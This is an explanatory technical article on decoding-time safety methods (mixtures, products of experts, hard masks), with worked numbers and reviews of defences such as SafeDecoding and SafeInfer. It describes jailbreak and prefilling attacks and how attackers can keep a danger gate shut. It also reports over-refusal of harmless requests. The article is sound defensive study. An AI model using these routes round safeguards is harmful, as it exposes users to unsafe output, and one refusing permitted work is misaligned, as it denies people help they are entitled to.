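# Combining a Language Model with a Safety Classifier at Decoding Time: Mixtures, Products of Experts and Hard Blocking

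## How a language model chooses a token and where a classifier can intervene

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, the decoder, uses those probabilities to pick one and add it to the text. Because the decoder is separate from the trained network, a developer can attach a second component, such as a classifier that estimates whether a text is harmful, to alter the probabilities before each pick. This approach, called decoding-time control, doesn't change the model's weights, so it takes far less computation than retraining.

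How much protection a safety classifier gives depends on the rule that combines it with the language model, especially on whether that rule leaves a harmful token with a small probability or zero probability. The generator is the language model whose output the developer wants to make safer. Its next-token distribution is the probability it gives each token in its vocabulary, given the text so far.

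### From scores to probabilities

The network does not produce probabilities directly. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out the usual last steps. The network condenses the text so far into a vector of numbers, the hidden state. Multiplying that vector by a matrix gives one real number per vocabulary entry, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. With z(v) for the logit of token v, and the sum running over the whole vocabulary,

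p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)).

In an invented vocabulary of four tokens, A leads to harm, B and C are safe, and D is nonsense. If their logits are 6.397, 5.521, 5.004 and 0, the exponentials are about 600, 250, 149 and 1. Dividing each by their total of 1,000 gives the generator's distribution, p = (0.60, 0.25, 0.149, 0.001), in which the harmful token is the most probable.

D has a far lower logit than the others but still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen. With a logit of −20, it would have about two chances in a trillion. No finite logit would make its probability zero, because the exponential of any real number is positive. *Reconciling the Discrete-Continuous Divide* (2021) states that softmax never returns a probability of zero, with or without a temperature. Temperature is a number T by which the decoder divides every logit before applying softmax. At T = 0.5, the four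 probabilities become roughly 0.81, 0.14, 0.05 and two in a million; at T = 2, they become 0.46, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.019. Lowering the temperature makes the harmful token more likely here because it already had the highest probability.

Training also favours leaving a little probability on every possible next word, even those that no competent writer would choose. A language model learns by predicting real text. As Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, its loss on each observed word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. This loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so ruling out a word that then appears would incur an enormous penalty. Hewitt and colleagues idealise the result as a blend of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one.

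Unlike softmax, some output functions can give a token a probability of exactly zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives softmax as the distribution that maximises the expected score plus a bonus for entropy, the spread of the distribution. The slope of the entropy term becomes infinite as any probability nears zero, so softmax never assigns a probability of zero. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty on the squared probabilities gives sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every score and assigns zero probability to any token that scores below it. For three tokens scored 3, 2 and 0, with the bonus or penalty weighted at 2, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

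*Sparse Text Generation* (2020) samples text directly from distributions of this sparse kind. Softmax nevertheless remains the de facto standard, according to *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021), which notes that the original sparse functions have to sort the logits and so run slowly on vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. In an ordinary language model, then, an exact zero has to come from somewhere other than the softmax. (A computer may round an extremely small exponential down to zero, but that is an accident of the number format and nobody should build a safety argument on it.)

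### Sampling, truncation and support

The decoder can take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. More often it samples, drawing a token at random with each token's chance equal to its probability. In the example, A comes up in about 60 draws out of 100. La Rosa (2026) reports in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that deployed systems sample by default, with default temperatures typically between 0.6 and 1.0.

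*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traced the incoherence of text sampled from the full distribution to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, which together receive too much probability. Truncation removes this tail. The decoder gives probability zero to every token outside an allowed set, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one. Top-k truncation allows the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation, which the paper introduced as nucleus sampling, allows the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, so the set is larger when probability is spread over more tokens.

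In the example, top-k with k = 3 removes D, and so does top-p with a threshold of 0.95. A top-p threshold of 0.8 keeps only A and B, whose probabilities, 0.60 and 0.25, sum to 0.85. If the decoder first applies a temperature of T = 2, their probabilities sum to only 0.75, so top-p also keeps C. Temperature doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because it never changes the order of the tokens.

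The support of the distribution is the set of tokens with probability above zero. It is the whole vocabulary under plain softmax and the allowed set after truncation. The same definition applies to complete responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a response is possible, however unlikely, unless at least one of those probabilities is zero.

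Truncation therefore sets some probabilities to exactly zero, but it removes tokens because they are improbable, not because they are harmful. None of the settings above removes A. With the threshold at 0.8, rescaling raises A from 0.60 to about 0.71, and greedy decoding always picks it. Truncation serves a different purpose. When La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, truncation helped where a higher temperature had badly degraded the output. On models whose accuracy had not dropped, no truncation method beat plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0.

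### Safety classifiers and expert models

A safety classifier is a model that takes a text, or the beginning of one, and estimates the probability that it is safe. The decoder can append each candidate token to the text so far and score each result with the classifier. Suppose the scores for the four tokens are c = (0.02, 0.98, 0.95, 0.99).

These four numbers can add up to 2.94 because each is the score for a separate yes-or-no question, so a high score for B does not lower the score for C. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the contrast by putting both kinds of output on one network. A language-model head ends in a softmax and produces a single distribution over the vocabulary. A classifier head applies a sigmoid, which maps a number into the range from 0 to 1, to each vocabulary entry independently. This design also saves time, because a separate classifier has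 to evaluate each candidate token individually. In the paper's dialogue-safety test, one such classifier took about 2.0 seconds per example while rescoring only the ten most likely tokens at each step. DIRECTOR took 0.32 seconds per example for the full vocabulary, compared with 0.23 for the language model alone.

An expert model is a second language model trained to produce safe text. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) made one by fine-tuning GPT-2 on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They paired it with an anti-expert, a language model fine-tuned on toxic comments. The higher the probability the anti-expert gives a token, the more it counts against that token. An expert returns its own full next-token distribution, so its probabilities add up to one. In the example, the safe expert gives s = (0.01, 0.50, 0.48, 0.01).

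| Token | Where it leads | Generator p | Classifier c | Safe expert s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harm | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | safe text | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| C | safe text | 0.149 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| D | nonsense | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Sum | | 1 | 2.94 | 1 |

D shows why the difference matters. The classifier gives it the highest score, which is reasonable because gibberish is harmless. Dividing the classifier's scores by 2.94 would make them sum to one, but D would then have the highest probability, 0.34. A classifier's scores don't measure whether a token makes sense in context, so the generator has to supply that information. The expert is itself a language model and gives D a low probability because D is bad English. It gives A the same low probability because safe text seldom contains A, and its probabilities alone don't show which reason applies to which token.

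### Prefix value and risk

What should a classifier estimate when the response is only half written? Judging the words so far is not enough. Suppose a user asks for a recipe for poison and the response begins "Certainly, you will need". Those words are innocuous, yet the response will probably end badly. The relevant quantity is the prefix value: the probability that a response begun in a given way will end up safe if the generator finishes it. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define it in these terms. Write x for the prompt, y₁…yₜ for the tokens so far, and r for a verdict on the complete response that equals 1 if it is safe and 0 otherwise. Then

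V(x, y₁…yₜ) = P(r = 1 | x, y₁…yₜ),

with the generator drawing all the remaining tokens. The definition ties the value to one particular generator. The same opening may have a high value under a model that tends to turn back into a refusal and a low one under a model that carries on.

Nobody can observe the prefix value directly, so a classifier has to learn it from the generator's finished responses. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) is an early design of this kind. Its predictor reads a partial text and estimates whether the finished text will have some attribute, such as formality. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which uses the method to control the difficulty of conversation, notes that predicting a future attribute is very different from ordinary text classification, so off-the-shelf classifiers are unsuitable. The scores c in the example are best read as estimates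 of prefix value, so c(A) = 0.02 means the classifier estimates that 2 per cent of responses continuing with A will be safe.

For complete responses there is a matching quantity. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, let U be a set of unsafe responses and define the risk of a model, for a given prompt, as the probability it assigns to that set,

p(U) = Σ p(y), summed over all responses y in U.

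The definition is useful even without a list of the members of U, because a theorem can cover every possible U. If each token in the example were a whole response and U contained only A, the generator's risk would be 0.60 and the expert's 0.01. Before the first token of a response, the prefix value is 1 − p(U).

### Where the second component can act

The mildest intervention changes all the probabilities. The decoder raises the probabilities of tokens that the classifier or expert rates highly, lowers the rest, and then samples as usual. It can average two distributions to get a mixture, or multiply and rescale them to get a product of experts. Yang and Klein reweight the generator's probabilities with a classifier, while Liu and colleagues use language models. With either method, a harmful token that had some probability beforehand may well have some afterwards, and this remainder is the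 residual unsafe probability.

A decoder can also remove tokens outright with a hard mask, usually by setting the logit of each unwanted token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Liu and colleagues use a hard mask for ordinary top-k and top-p truncation. Einbinder and colleagues use one for safety, removing every token whose estimated prefix value falls below a threshold. In both cases, renormalization redistributes the removed tokens' probability among the remaining tokens.

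Finally, a classifier can check the prompt or the text, and the system can block the response when the predicted risk is too high. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) places safe-response strategies like this after generation and describes them as the last line of defence. Einbinder and colleagues observe that blocking does not determine what the user should get instead. The system can abstain, which means that it returns nothing and does not reassign the blocked response's probability to other responses. Kalai and colleagues' method abstains when it cannot find enough agreement among several models.

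Reducing A's probability from 0.60 to one in a million still leaves a risk that accumulates, because the decoder draws again for every token of every response and any remaining unsafe probability applies each time. When Liu and colleagues drew 25 continuations from unmodified GPT-2 for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, 52 per cent of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. Kalai and colleagues caution that their bounds hold per prompt and that leaked information can accumulate over repeated calls. If a rule sets a token's probability to exactly zero on every draw, the token cannot appear, however many draws are made.

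## Linear mixing: averaging the probabilities

The simplest way to combine a generator with a second component is to average their probabilities. Linear mixing gives each component a positive weight, with the weights summing to one, and takes the weighted average separately for every token. For components p₁, …, pₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ, the mixture is

m(v) = w₁p₁(v) + w₂p₂(v) + … + wₙpₙ(v).

The averaged probabilities already sum to one, so the decoder does not need to rescale them. People who combine forecasts call this rule linear pooling, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes it as the most common way to aggregate forecasts. Linear pooling is a poor way to block a harmful token, because a low probability from one component cannot cancel a high probability from another.

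### The lower bound on every token

No term in the sum is negative, so m(v) is zero only if every component gives v a probability of zero. The support of a mixture is therefore the union of the components' supports. Dropping all the terms but one also gives a lower bound:

m(v) ≥ wᵢpᵢ(v), for every component i.

A token's probability in the mixture is at least wᵢ times the probability that component i gives it, whatever the other components do. Suppose a perfect expert gives the harmful token A a probability of zero. The generator gives A 0.60, so an equal-weight average would still give it 0.30. To bring A down to one in a million, the developer would have to cut the generator's weight to about 1 in 600,000, which would make the mixture almost identical to the expert's own distribution.

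The expert in the running example gives A a probability of 0.01. No choice of weights can bring the mixture's probability of A below 0.01, since an average is never smaller than the smallest number in it. Likewise, for any set U of unsafe outputs, the mixture's risk m(U) is the weighted average of the components' risks, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them.

The table below shows the example at equal weights. The last column uses the classifier's scores divided by their sum, 2.94, because the components of a mixture must be probability distributions.

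| Token | Generator p | Average of p and expert s | Average of p and normalised classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (harm) | 0.60 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| B (safe) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.292 |
| C (safe) | 0.149 | 0.3145 | 0.236 |
| D (nonsense) | 0.001 | 0.0055 | 0.169 |

Averaging with the expert roughly halves A's probability. B is now the most probable token, so a greedy decoder would avoid A, but a sampling decoder would still draw A three times in ten.

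Averaging with the classifier is worse. A drops by about the same amount but remains the most probable token, while D, a nonsensical token that the classifier scores highly, rises from 0.001 to 0.169. The problem is much larger with a realistic vocabulary. If a classifier approves nearly all of 50,000 tokens, its normalised scores are close to 1/50,000 each, and an equal-weight mixture would pick an almost random token about half the time.

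### What the average optimises

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. For outcomes drawn from p and predictions made with q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)).

This is the average extra loss (negative log-probability, as in training) from using q instead of p. It is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite if q gives zero probability to anything p can produce.

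Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, recall a known result: the equal-weight mixture of two distributions is the q that minimises the average of KL(p₁‖q) and KL(p₂‖q). A line of algebra shows why, and it covers any weights. For every q,

Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖q) = Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖m) + KL(m‖q).

Only the last term depends on q, and it vanishes when q = m.

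The criterion penalizes failure to cover any component's output, even output that nobody wants. With natural logarithms, the equal-weight mixture of p and s has an average divergence of about 0.26 from the two. The safe expert alone would score about 1.05, almost entirely because it gives A so little probability. A distribution that gives A zero probability would be the safest choice, but its score would be infinite, the worst possible.

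### What averaging is still good for

That is a sensible standard for forecasting. Taking logarithms of the lower bound gives

−log m(v) ≤ −log pᵢ(v) + log(1/wᵢ),

so an equal-weight mixture of two models never has a loss more than log 2, or one bit, above that of the better model, whichever one that turns out to be. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove a companion result for equal weights: on every single data point, the logarithm of the mixture's probability is at least the average of the components' logarithms. Someone who does not know which of several models to trust gets real insurance from averaging. The inequality that provides the insurance is also the one that keeps A alive.

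Neyman notes that linear pooling often outperforms more elaborate methods, which tend to overfit, and that the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities the experts give to that outcome. In a decoder, the pooled probability of A therefore stays the same if the experts only shift probability among B, C and D.

Neyman gives an example of averaging failing that resembles the safety problem. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, finds nothing, and reports probabilities of 0.04, 49.98 and 49.98 per cent. Another looks under the second bed and reports 49.98, 0.04 and 49.98. Together, these reports make it almost certain that the monster is under the third bed, yet the average gives that bed only 49.98 per cent and leaves about 25 per cent on each of the beds already checked. A safety classifier is like an expert who has checked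 a bed. Its low score for A is specific evidence, and averaging weakens that evidence by combining it with the generator's probability, which reflects no such evidence.

Razafindralambo and colleagues compare the mixture to a logical OR, because an outcome is possible if any component allows it. This can help safety in one respect, since the lower bound also applies to good tokens. If the generator gives an apology almost no probability and the expert gives it 0.8, an equal-weight mixture gives it at least 0.4. Averaging can therefore reliably make a refusal available to the decoder, though it can't rule out the harmful answer.

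### Mixing tokens and mixing whole responses

A developer can also mix at the level of complete responses. The system picks component i with probability wᵢ and uses it to generate the entire response. A response y then has probability M(y) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(y), and the system's risk is exactly the weighted average of the components' risks.

Written out token by token, this procedure is again a mixture, but its weights move. By the rule for conditional probability, the distribution of the next token after the text y₁…yₜ is

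M(v | y₁…yₜ) = Σ ωᵢ pᵢ(v | y₁…yₜ), with ωᵢ = wᵢpᵢ(y₁…yₜ) / Σ wⱼpⱼ(y₁…yₜ).

Each component's current weight is its original weight multiplied by the probability it gave the text so far, then rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule for inferring which component generated the text, so a component that predicted the text well gains weight.

In the example, the generator and the safe expert start with a weight of one half each. If the first token is B, the generator's weight falls to one third, because the expert gave B a higher probability. If it is A, the generator's weight rises to 0.30/0.305, or about 98 per cent. Suppose that after A the generator continues the harmful text with probability 0.9 at each token and the expert with probability 0.1. One more harmful token then raises the generator's weight to 99.8 per cent, so the expert loses its influence when the text has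 become unsafe.

Keeping the weights fixed at every token avoids this. In a harmful response of ten tokens, the nine tokens after the first then have an average probability of 0.5. The response's total probability is about 0.06 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent under the response-level mixture.

Fixed weights bring a different danger, because they can produce responses that neither component is likely to write. For example, two models might each give two-step advice on cleaning a floor. At each step, regardless of what came before, one recommends bleach with probability 0.99 and ammonia otherwise, while the other does the reverse. Using both products releases toxic gas. Each model alone recommends both about 2 per cent of the time, and so does a response-level mixture. Averaging the models token by token with equal weights does so half the time. The bound on risk for a single average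 doesn't apply to a text built from many averages.

### Adding a score and taking the best token

Several published designs add or interpolate probabilities but are not strictly mixtures. ARGS, a decoding method from 2024, takes a shortlist of the generator's most probable tokens, adds a weighted score from a reward model (a model trained to rate text) to each token's probability, and chooses the token with the highest total. It does not normalise the scores over the vocabulary, so the totals are not probabilities.

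If the classifier's scores are used as the reward, with weight w, A totals 0.60 + 0.02w and B totals 0.25 + 0.98w. B overtakes A once w exceeds about 0.36. The nonsense token D would overtake B once w exceeds about 25, which is a good reason to use a shortlist that excludes D.

When B wins, A never appears at this step because the decoder picks only the token with the highest total. Adding the scores does not itself rule A out. If the decoder instead sampled from a softmax of the totals for A, B and C at w = 1, A would come up about 22 per cent of the time.

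### SafeDecoding and the weight above one

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, built a defence against jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They had observed that, even under attack, the opening words of a refusal are still among the generator's more probable tokens. To make an expert, they collected 36 harmful questions, had the generator answer them, kept only the refusals, and fine-tuned a copy of the generator on those. They used at most 72 examples, and training took under a minute.

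At each protected step, the decoder first builds a shared candidate set. It takes the top k tokens from the generator and the top k from the expert, and increases k until the two lists have at least c tokens in common (five in the main experiments). It then gives each candidate the value

P(v) = p(v) + α(s(v) − p(v)) = (1 − α)p(v) + αs(v).

For α between 0 and 1, this is a linear mixture with weights 1 − α and α. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which makes the formula 3s − 2p. The generator's weight is now negative, so the lower bound no longer applies, and the result goes past the expert's probability, away from the generator's. Neyman's generalised linear pool has the same form, starting from a prior estimate and sometimes moving the result further than any expert's forecast. That works for a quantity that can take any value, such as economic growth, but here it can give negative values,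 which are not valid probabilities.

The value for a token v is negative when s(v) is less than (1 − 1/α)p(v). At α = 3, this happens to any token to which the expert assigns less than two thirds of the generator's probability, whether or not the token is harmful. For example, a harmless word whose probability drops from 0.30 to 0.19 after the fine-tuning would get a negative value.

Xu and colleagues state only that they normalise the values so that they sum to one, which leaves open what happens to a negative value. Dividing by the sum cannot be the whole answer. If the candidates were A and B alone, their values would be −1.17 and 1.00, with a sum of −0.17, and division would give A a "probability" of 6.88. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, mention softmax as one way to carry out the step. Another is to clip negative values to zero before rescaling. With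 all four tokens of the example as candidates, the two readings differ a good deal:

| Token | 3s − 2p | Clipped at zero and rescaled | Softmax of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (harm) | −1.170 | 0 | 0.043 |
| B (safe) | 1.000 | 0.461 | 0.378 |
| C (safe) | 1.142 | 0.526 | 0.436 |
| D (nonsense) | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.143 |

Clipping sets A's probability to exactly zero. Softmax brings it back to 4 per cent and raises the nonsense token to 14 per cent, because it treats probabilities as if they were logits. The ambiguity probably had little effect on the main results, since the experiments used greedy decoding, which picks the token with the largest value under either reading. When Xu and colleagues tried top-p sampling instead, attack success rose with p. They explain that the decoder was again sampling harmful tokens whose probabilities had been reduced, so at least some of those tokens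 still had positive probability.

Tokens outside the candidate set get zero probability, but they are excluded based on their rank rather than whether they are harmful. A harmful token that the generator ranks first enters the set as soon as k reaches its rank in the expert's list. The more the two models disagree, the further down both lists the search has to go to find five shared tokens, so disagreement makes the filter looser. The search can also pick up tokens that make no sense in context. Xu and colleagues avoided public fine-tuning data because it shifts the expert's distribution so far that the shared tokens may be ungrammatical.

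The method applies its rule only to the first two tokens of a response, and the generator writes the rest alone. Xu and colleagues focused on the opening because they reasoned that jailbreaks succeed largely by getting the model to start by agreeing. Applying the rule throughout could also make the model overly conservative and would take more computation.

The results were strong on the models of that time. On Vicuna-7b, a weakly protected chat model, the combination cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that optimises a string of characters to append to the prompt, from 100 to 4 per cent. It cut the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt, from 88 to 4 per cent. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63. The combination also did better than the expert alone, which scored 3.46 on MT-Bench because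 it refused harmless requests too, and which let through 18 per cent of the PAIR attacks.

The success rates come from searching for stock refusal phrases, which cannot detect an answer that refuses and then complies. Xu and colleagues report that 31 of 250 responses (12 per cent) began with a refusal and later agreed to the request. They call such cases rare, but that is a considerable share for a safety measure, and a rule that stops after two tokens can be expected to fail this way. The defence also did much less for Dolphin, a model released without safety training. One attack that wraps the request in nested fiction still succeeded every time.

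### SafeInfer's union operator

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SAFEINFER*, use an operator called union, which suggests an OR like that of a mixture. What the design does with it is subtraction. It first adds a vector, computed from examples of safe answers, to the generator's hidden state. It then brings in a model fine-tuned on harmful answers, whose next-token distribution can be written u. The union of p and u is a softmax of the larger of the two log-probabilities at each token. Since the exponential undoes the logarithm, this is simply the larger probability, rescaled:

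C(v) = max(p(v), u(v)) / Z, where Z = Σ max(p(v), u(v)).

The final score is p(v) − λC(v), where the developer sets the strength λ. If the generator rates a token at least as highly as the harmful model does, the score equals p(v)(1 − λ/Z). The probabilities of all such tokens shrink by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. A token that the harmful model rates higher than the generator does loses a larger share of its probability, and its score is negative when u(v)/p(v) exceeds Z/λ.

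Suppose the harmful model gives the four tokens u = (0.90, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01). Then Z = 1.309, and A's score is 0.60 − 0.688λ. At λ = 0.5 the score is still positive, and after clipping and rescaling A still has about 51 per cent, down from 60. Its score turns negative only when λ passes 0.87. At λ = 1, A and D both have negative scores, and B and C share the probability in their original proportions, about 63 to 37. As with SafeDecoding, whether a negative score becomes a true zero depends on the step that turns scores into probabilities. The union itself gives a token zero only if both models do.

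Banerjee and colleagues measured attack success on Llama-2 with harmful questions asked directly. Using the subtraction and the hidden-state vector together lowered it from 49.1 to 3.6 per cent on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and from 20.0 to 2.7 per cent on another set, AdvBench. Most of the reduction came from the subtraction. On HEx-PHI, attack success was 5.5 per cent with the subtraction alone and 23.6 per cent with the vector alone. On AdvBench, the subtraction alone did slightly better than the two together, at 1.9 per cent.

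### Switching between intersection and union

Wang and colleagues showed the weakness of protecting only the opening of a response in 2025. They tested prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. With ten tokens supplied, Llama2-7b produced harmful continuations 33.0 per cent of the time without a defence and 33.9 per cent with SafeDecoding. For Vicuna, the rates were 68.2 per cent without a defence and 64.6 per cent with SafeDecoding.

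The expert in Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding is TinyLlama, a much smaller model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained to stop a harmful answer after it has begun. The small model also speeds up generation by drafting three tokens at a time, which the large model then checks in parallel.

The share of drafted tokens that survive the check, which Wang and colleagues call the match ratio, serves as a measure of danger. On a harmless question the two models mostly agree. On a jailbreak, the large model tends to comply while the small one refuses, and the ratio drops. The decoder computes the ratio after every seven tokens and uses it to choose between two schemes. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has the comparison the wrong way round, presumably a misprint, since the text consistently pairs a low ratio with the safety scheme.)

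When the match ratio is high, the decoder uses SafeDecoding's intersection of top tokens, or the generator's own list if the intersection contains none of the generator's most likely tokens. For the Llama 2 models, α is 0.3 in this case. When the match ratio is low, the candidates are the union of the two models' top ten tokens, and α is 0.8.

Once an attacker has steered the generator into compliance, it often gives a refusal a low probability, so an intersection would discard it. The union is the safe choice because it keeps every token that the expert ranks highly, and the large α then favours those tokens.

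Both Llama 2 settings are below one, so on the candidate set these are linear mixtures, up to rescaling, and the lower bound applies. If the candidate sets contain all four tokens, A has probability 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.423 under the intersection scheme and 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.128 under the union scheme. The union always includes the generator's top token, so it can never exclude A.

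Greedy decoding, which Wang and colleagues used throughout, again keeps A out of the text. Under the union scheme, even if the generator were certain of a harmful token and the expert gave it almost no probability, a refusal token would be chosen if the expert gave it more than 25 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.25 equals 0.2 × 1. With sampling, the harmful token would still come up in a substantial share of draws. For Vicuna, which was easier to attack, they raised α to 2 in the union scheme. This is again extrapolation, and it leaves the same question about negative values open.

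In the ten-token prefilling test, the method cut the rate of harmful continuations to 3.6 per cent on Llama2-7b and 10.9 per cent on Vicuna. On the newer Llama3.1-8b, it fell from 46.7 to 2.5 per cent. Longer openings were harder to recover from. With forty tokens supplied, the rate for Llama2-7b rose to 9.7 per cent.

Refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions rose only from 20.0 to 20.8 per cent on Llama2-7b, compared with 28.4 per cent under SafeDecoding. The method lowered scores in mathematics, at which TinyLlama is very weak. Llama2-13b's score on school problems fell from 32.3 to 26.5 per cent, and Llama3.1-8b's from 81.8 to 75.2. The method also did worse than SafeDecoding against PAIR on Vicuna, where 18 per cent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 4 per cent under SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ in conversational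 style.

### Gates and the cost of a miss

Switching schemes according to the apparent danger is a form of gating, and later work has reduced the computation the gate needs. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model* (2026) uses the activity of a single neuron to balance the generator's own capabilities against guidance from an expert that takes little compute to train. The paper claims that the method takes less compute to train and carries over better to models of different sizes.

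When a gate decides which prompts get protected decoding, the overall risk is again a weighted average, this time across prompts, whatever rule the protected branch uses. Suppose the gate fails to open on 2 per cent of harmful requests, and the unprotected generator gives harmful answers to 60 per cent of those. Then at least 1.2 per cent of harmful requests get a harmful answer, even if the protected branch never gives one. The miss rate acts as the generator's weight, and multiplying it by the generator's risk on the missed requests gives the lower bound.

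Those requests are unlikely to be a random sample, because an attacker will look for prompts that leave the gate shut. With the match ratio, such a prompt jailbreaks both the small model and the large one, so their outputs match and the decoder stays with the intersection. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding also starts every response in the intersection scheme and has no match ratio until it has written seven tokens, so it may already have written a harmful opening before it can switch.

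## Products of experts: multiplying the probabilities

Multiplying the components lets a low number pull down a high one, which averaging prevents. Suppose each of n components gives every token v a number fᵢ(v) that is at least zero, and each has a positive weight wᵢ. Their weighted product is

P(v) = f₁(v)^w₁ × f₂(v)^w₂ × … × fₙ(v)^wₙ / Z.

The products do not add up to one, so the decoder divides each by the normalising constant Z, their sum over the whole vocabulary. Before this rescaling, the combination is a plain product when every weight is 1 and a weighted geometric mean when the weights sum to 1.

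The table applies the rule to the running example, in which the generator gives the harmful token A a probability of 0.60, the classifier scores it 0.02 and the safe expert gives it 0.01.

| Token | p × c | p × c² | p × s | √(p × s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harm) | 0.030 | 0.0006 | 0.030 | 0.110 |
| B (safe) | 0.613 | 0.639 | 0.617 | 0.504 |
| C (safe) | 0.354 | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.381 |
| D (nonsense) | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
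| Z before rescaling | 0.400 | 0.376 | 0.203 | 0.702 |

Averaging with either partner left A's probability at about 0.30. The plain product lowers it to 0.030, and the geometric mean, which gives each model half the weight, lowers it to 0.110. The nonsense token D, which averaging with the classifier raised to 0.169, stays near zero because the classifier's probability is now multiplied by the generator's low one.

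Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(v) = w₁ log f₁(v) + … + wₙ log fₙ(v) − log Z.

A language model's logits are its log-probabilities up to a constant, so a decoder can multiply two models' probabilities by adding their weighted logits and applying softmax once. To include a classifier, it adds w log c(v) to the logit of each token v. The logarithm of 0.02 is about −3.91, so A's logit falls from 6.397 to 2.485, while B's falls only from 5.521 to 5.501. Combining two language models this way requires a shared vocabulary. Separately trained models generally lack one, as Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*.

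### From opinion pools to products of experts

Statisticians studied this rule as a way to combine human judgements. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews methods for aggregating numerical expert opinions. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) cites that review for the logarithmic opinion pool, a weighted average of log-probabilities. Earlier research had mostly sought the best weights for existing experts. Hinton instead trained the experts together, so that each could specialise, and called the combination a product of experts.

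He argued that a product can be sharper than its individual models, whereas a mixture cannot. In a model of sentences, one expert might check that the tenses agree, another that subject and verb agree in number, and a third that adjectives come in the right order. Each expert alone would accept a lot of bad text, but their product concentrates probability on sentences that satisfy all three.

Hinton also describes a way to sample from the product. Each expert draws an output independently, and they all draw again until their draws agree. In the example, the generator and the safe expert both draw A in 0.6 per cent of rounds and both draw B in 12.5 per cent. They agree on some token in 20.3 per cent of rounds, which is Z for the plain product. A accounts for 0.6 of those 20.3 points, or 3 per cent.

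A classifier fits the same scheme. The generator draws a token v, and the system keeps it with probability c(v); otherwise, it draws again. The classifier's scores need not sum to one, because dividing by Z normalizes the product. Hinton notes that a factor in the product does not have to be a probability, as long as it is positive.

### When one component gives exactly zero

If component i has a positive weight and fᵢ(v) = 0, then fᵢ(v)^wᵢ is also zero. Multiplying it by the other components' finite values and dividing by a positive Z still gives zero, so v has zero probability. In the logarithmic form, log 0 is minus infinity, and adding finite terms cannot change that.

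Conversely, if every component gives v a positive number, the product is positive. The product's support is therefore the intersection of the components' supports, whereas a mixture's support is their union. For this reason, Razafindralambo and colleagues compare the product to a logical AND.

Under this zero rule, any component can veto a token by giving it a value of zero, provided two conditions hold. The component's weight must be positive, because a weight of zero turns all its values into 1 and removes it from the calculation. At least one token must also have a nonzero value from every component. Otherwise, Z is zero and the formula gives no distribution.

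However, ordinary networks do not meet the rule's premise, because softmax and sigmoid outputs are positive for every finite input. A plain generator and a plain classifier therefore never bring A to exactly zero. An earlier technical report with the same title, by Hinton (2000), describes outputs that violate a constraint as "ruled out by their low probability". That wording is reasonable for modelling data but too strong for a safety guarantee, because a decoder that draws repeatedly can eventually produce a low-probability output.

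The product is also the best compromise under a different standard from the one that favours the mixture. The mixture minimises the average of KL(pᵢ‖q). Reversing the arguments gives KL(q‖pᵢ), which is infinite when q includes anything a component rules out. For weights that sum to one, with g as the normalised geometric mean, every distribution q satisfies

Σ wᵢ KL(q‖pᵢ) = KL(q‖g) + log(1/Z).

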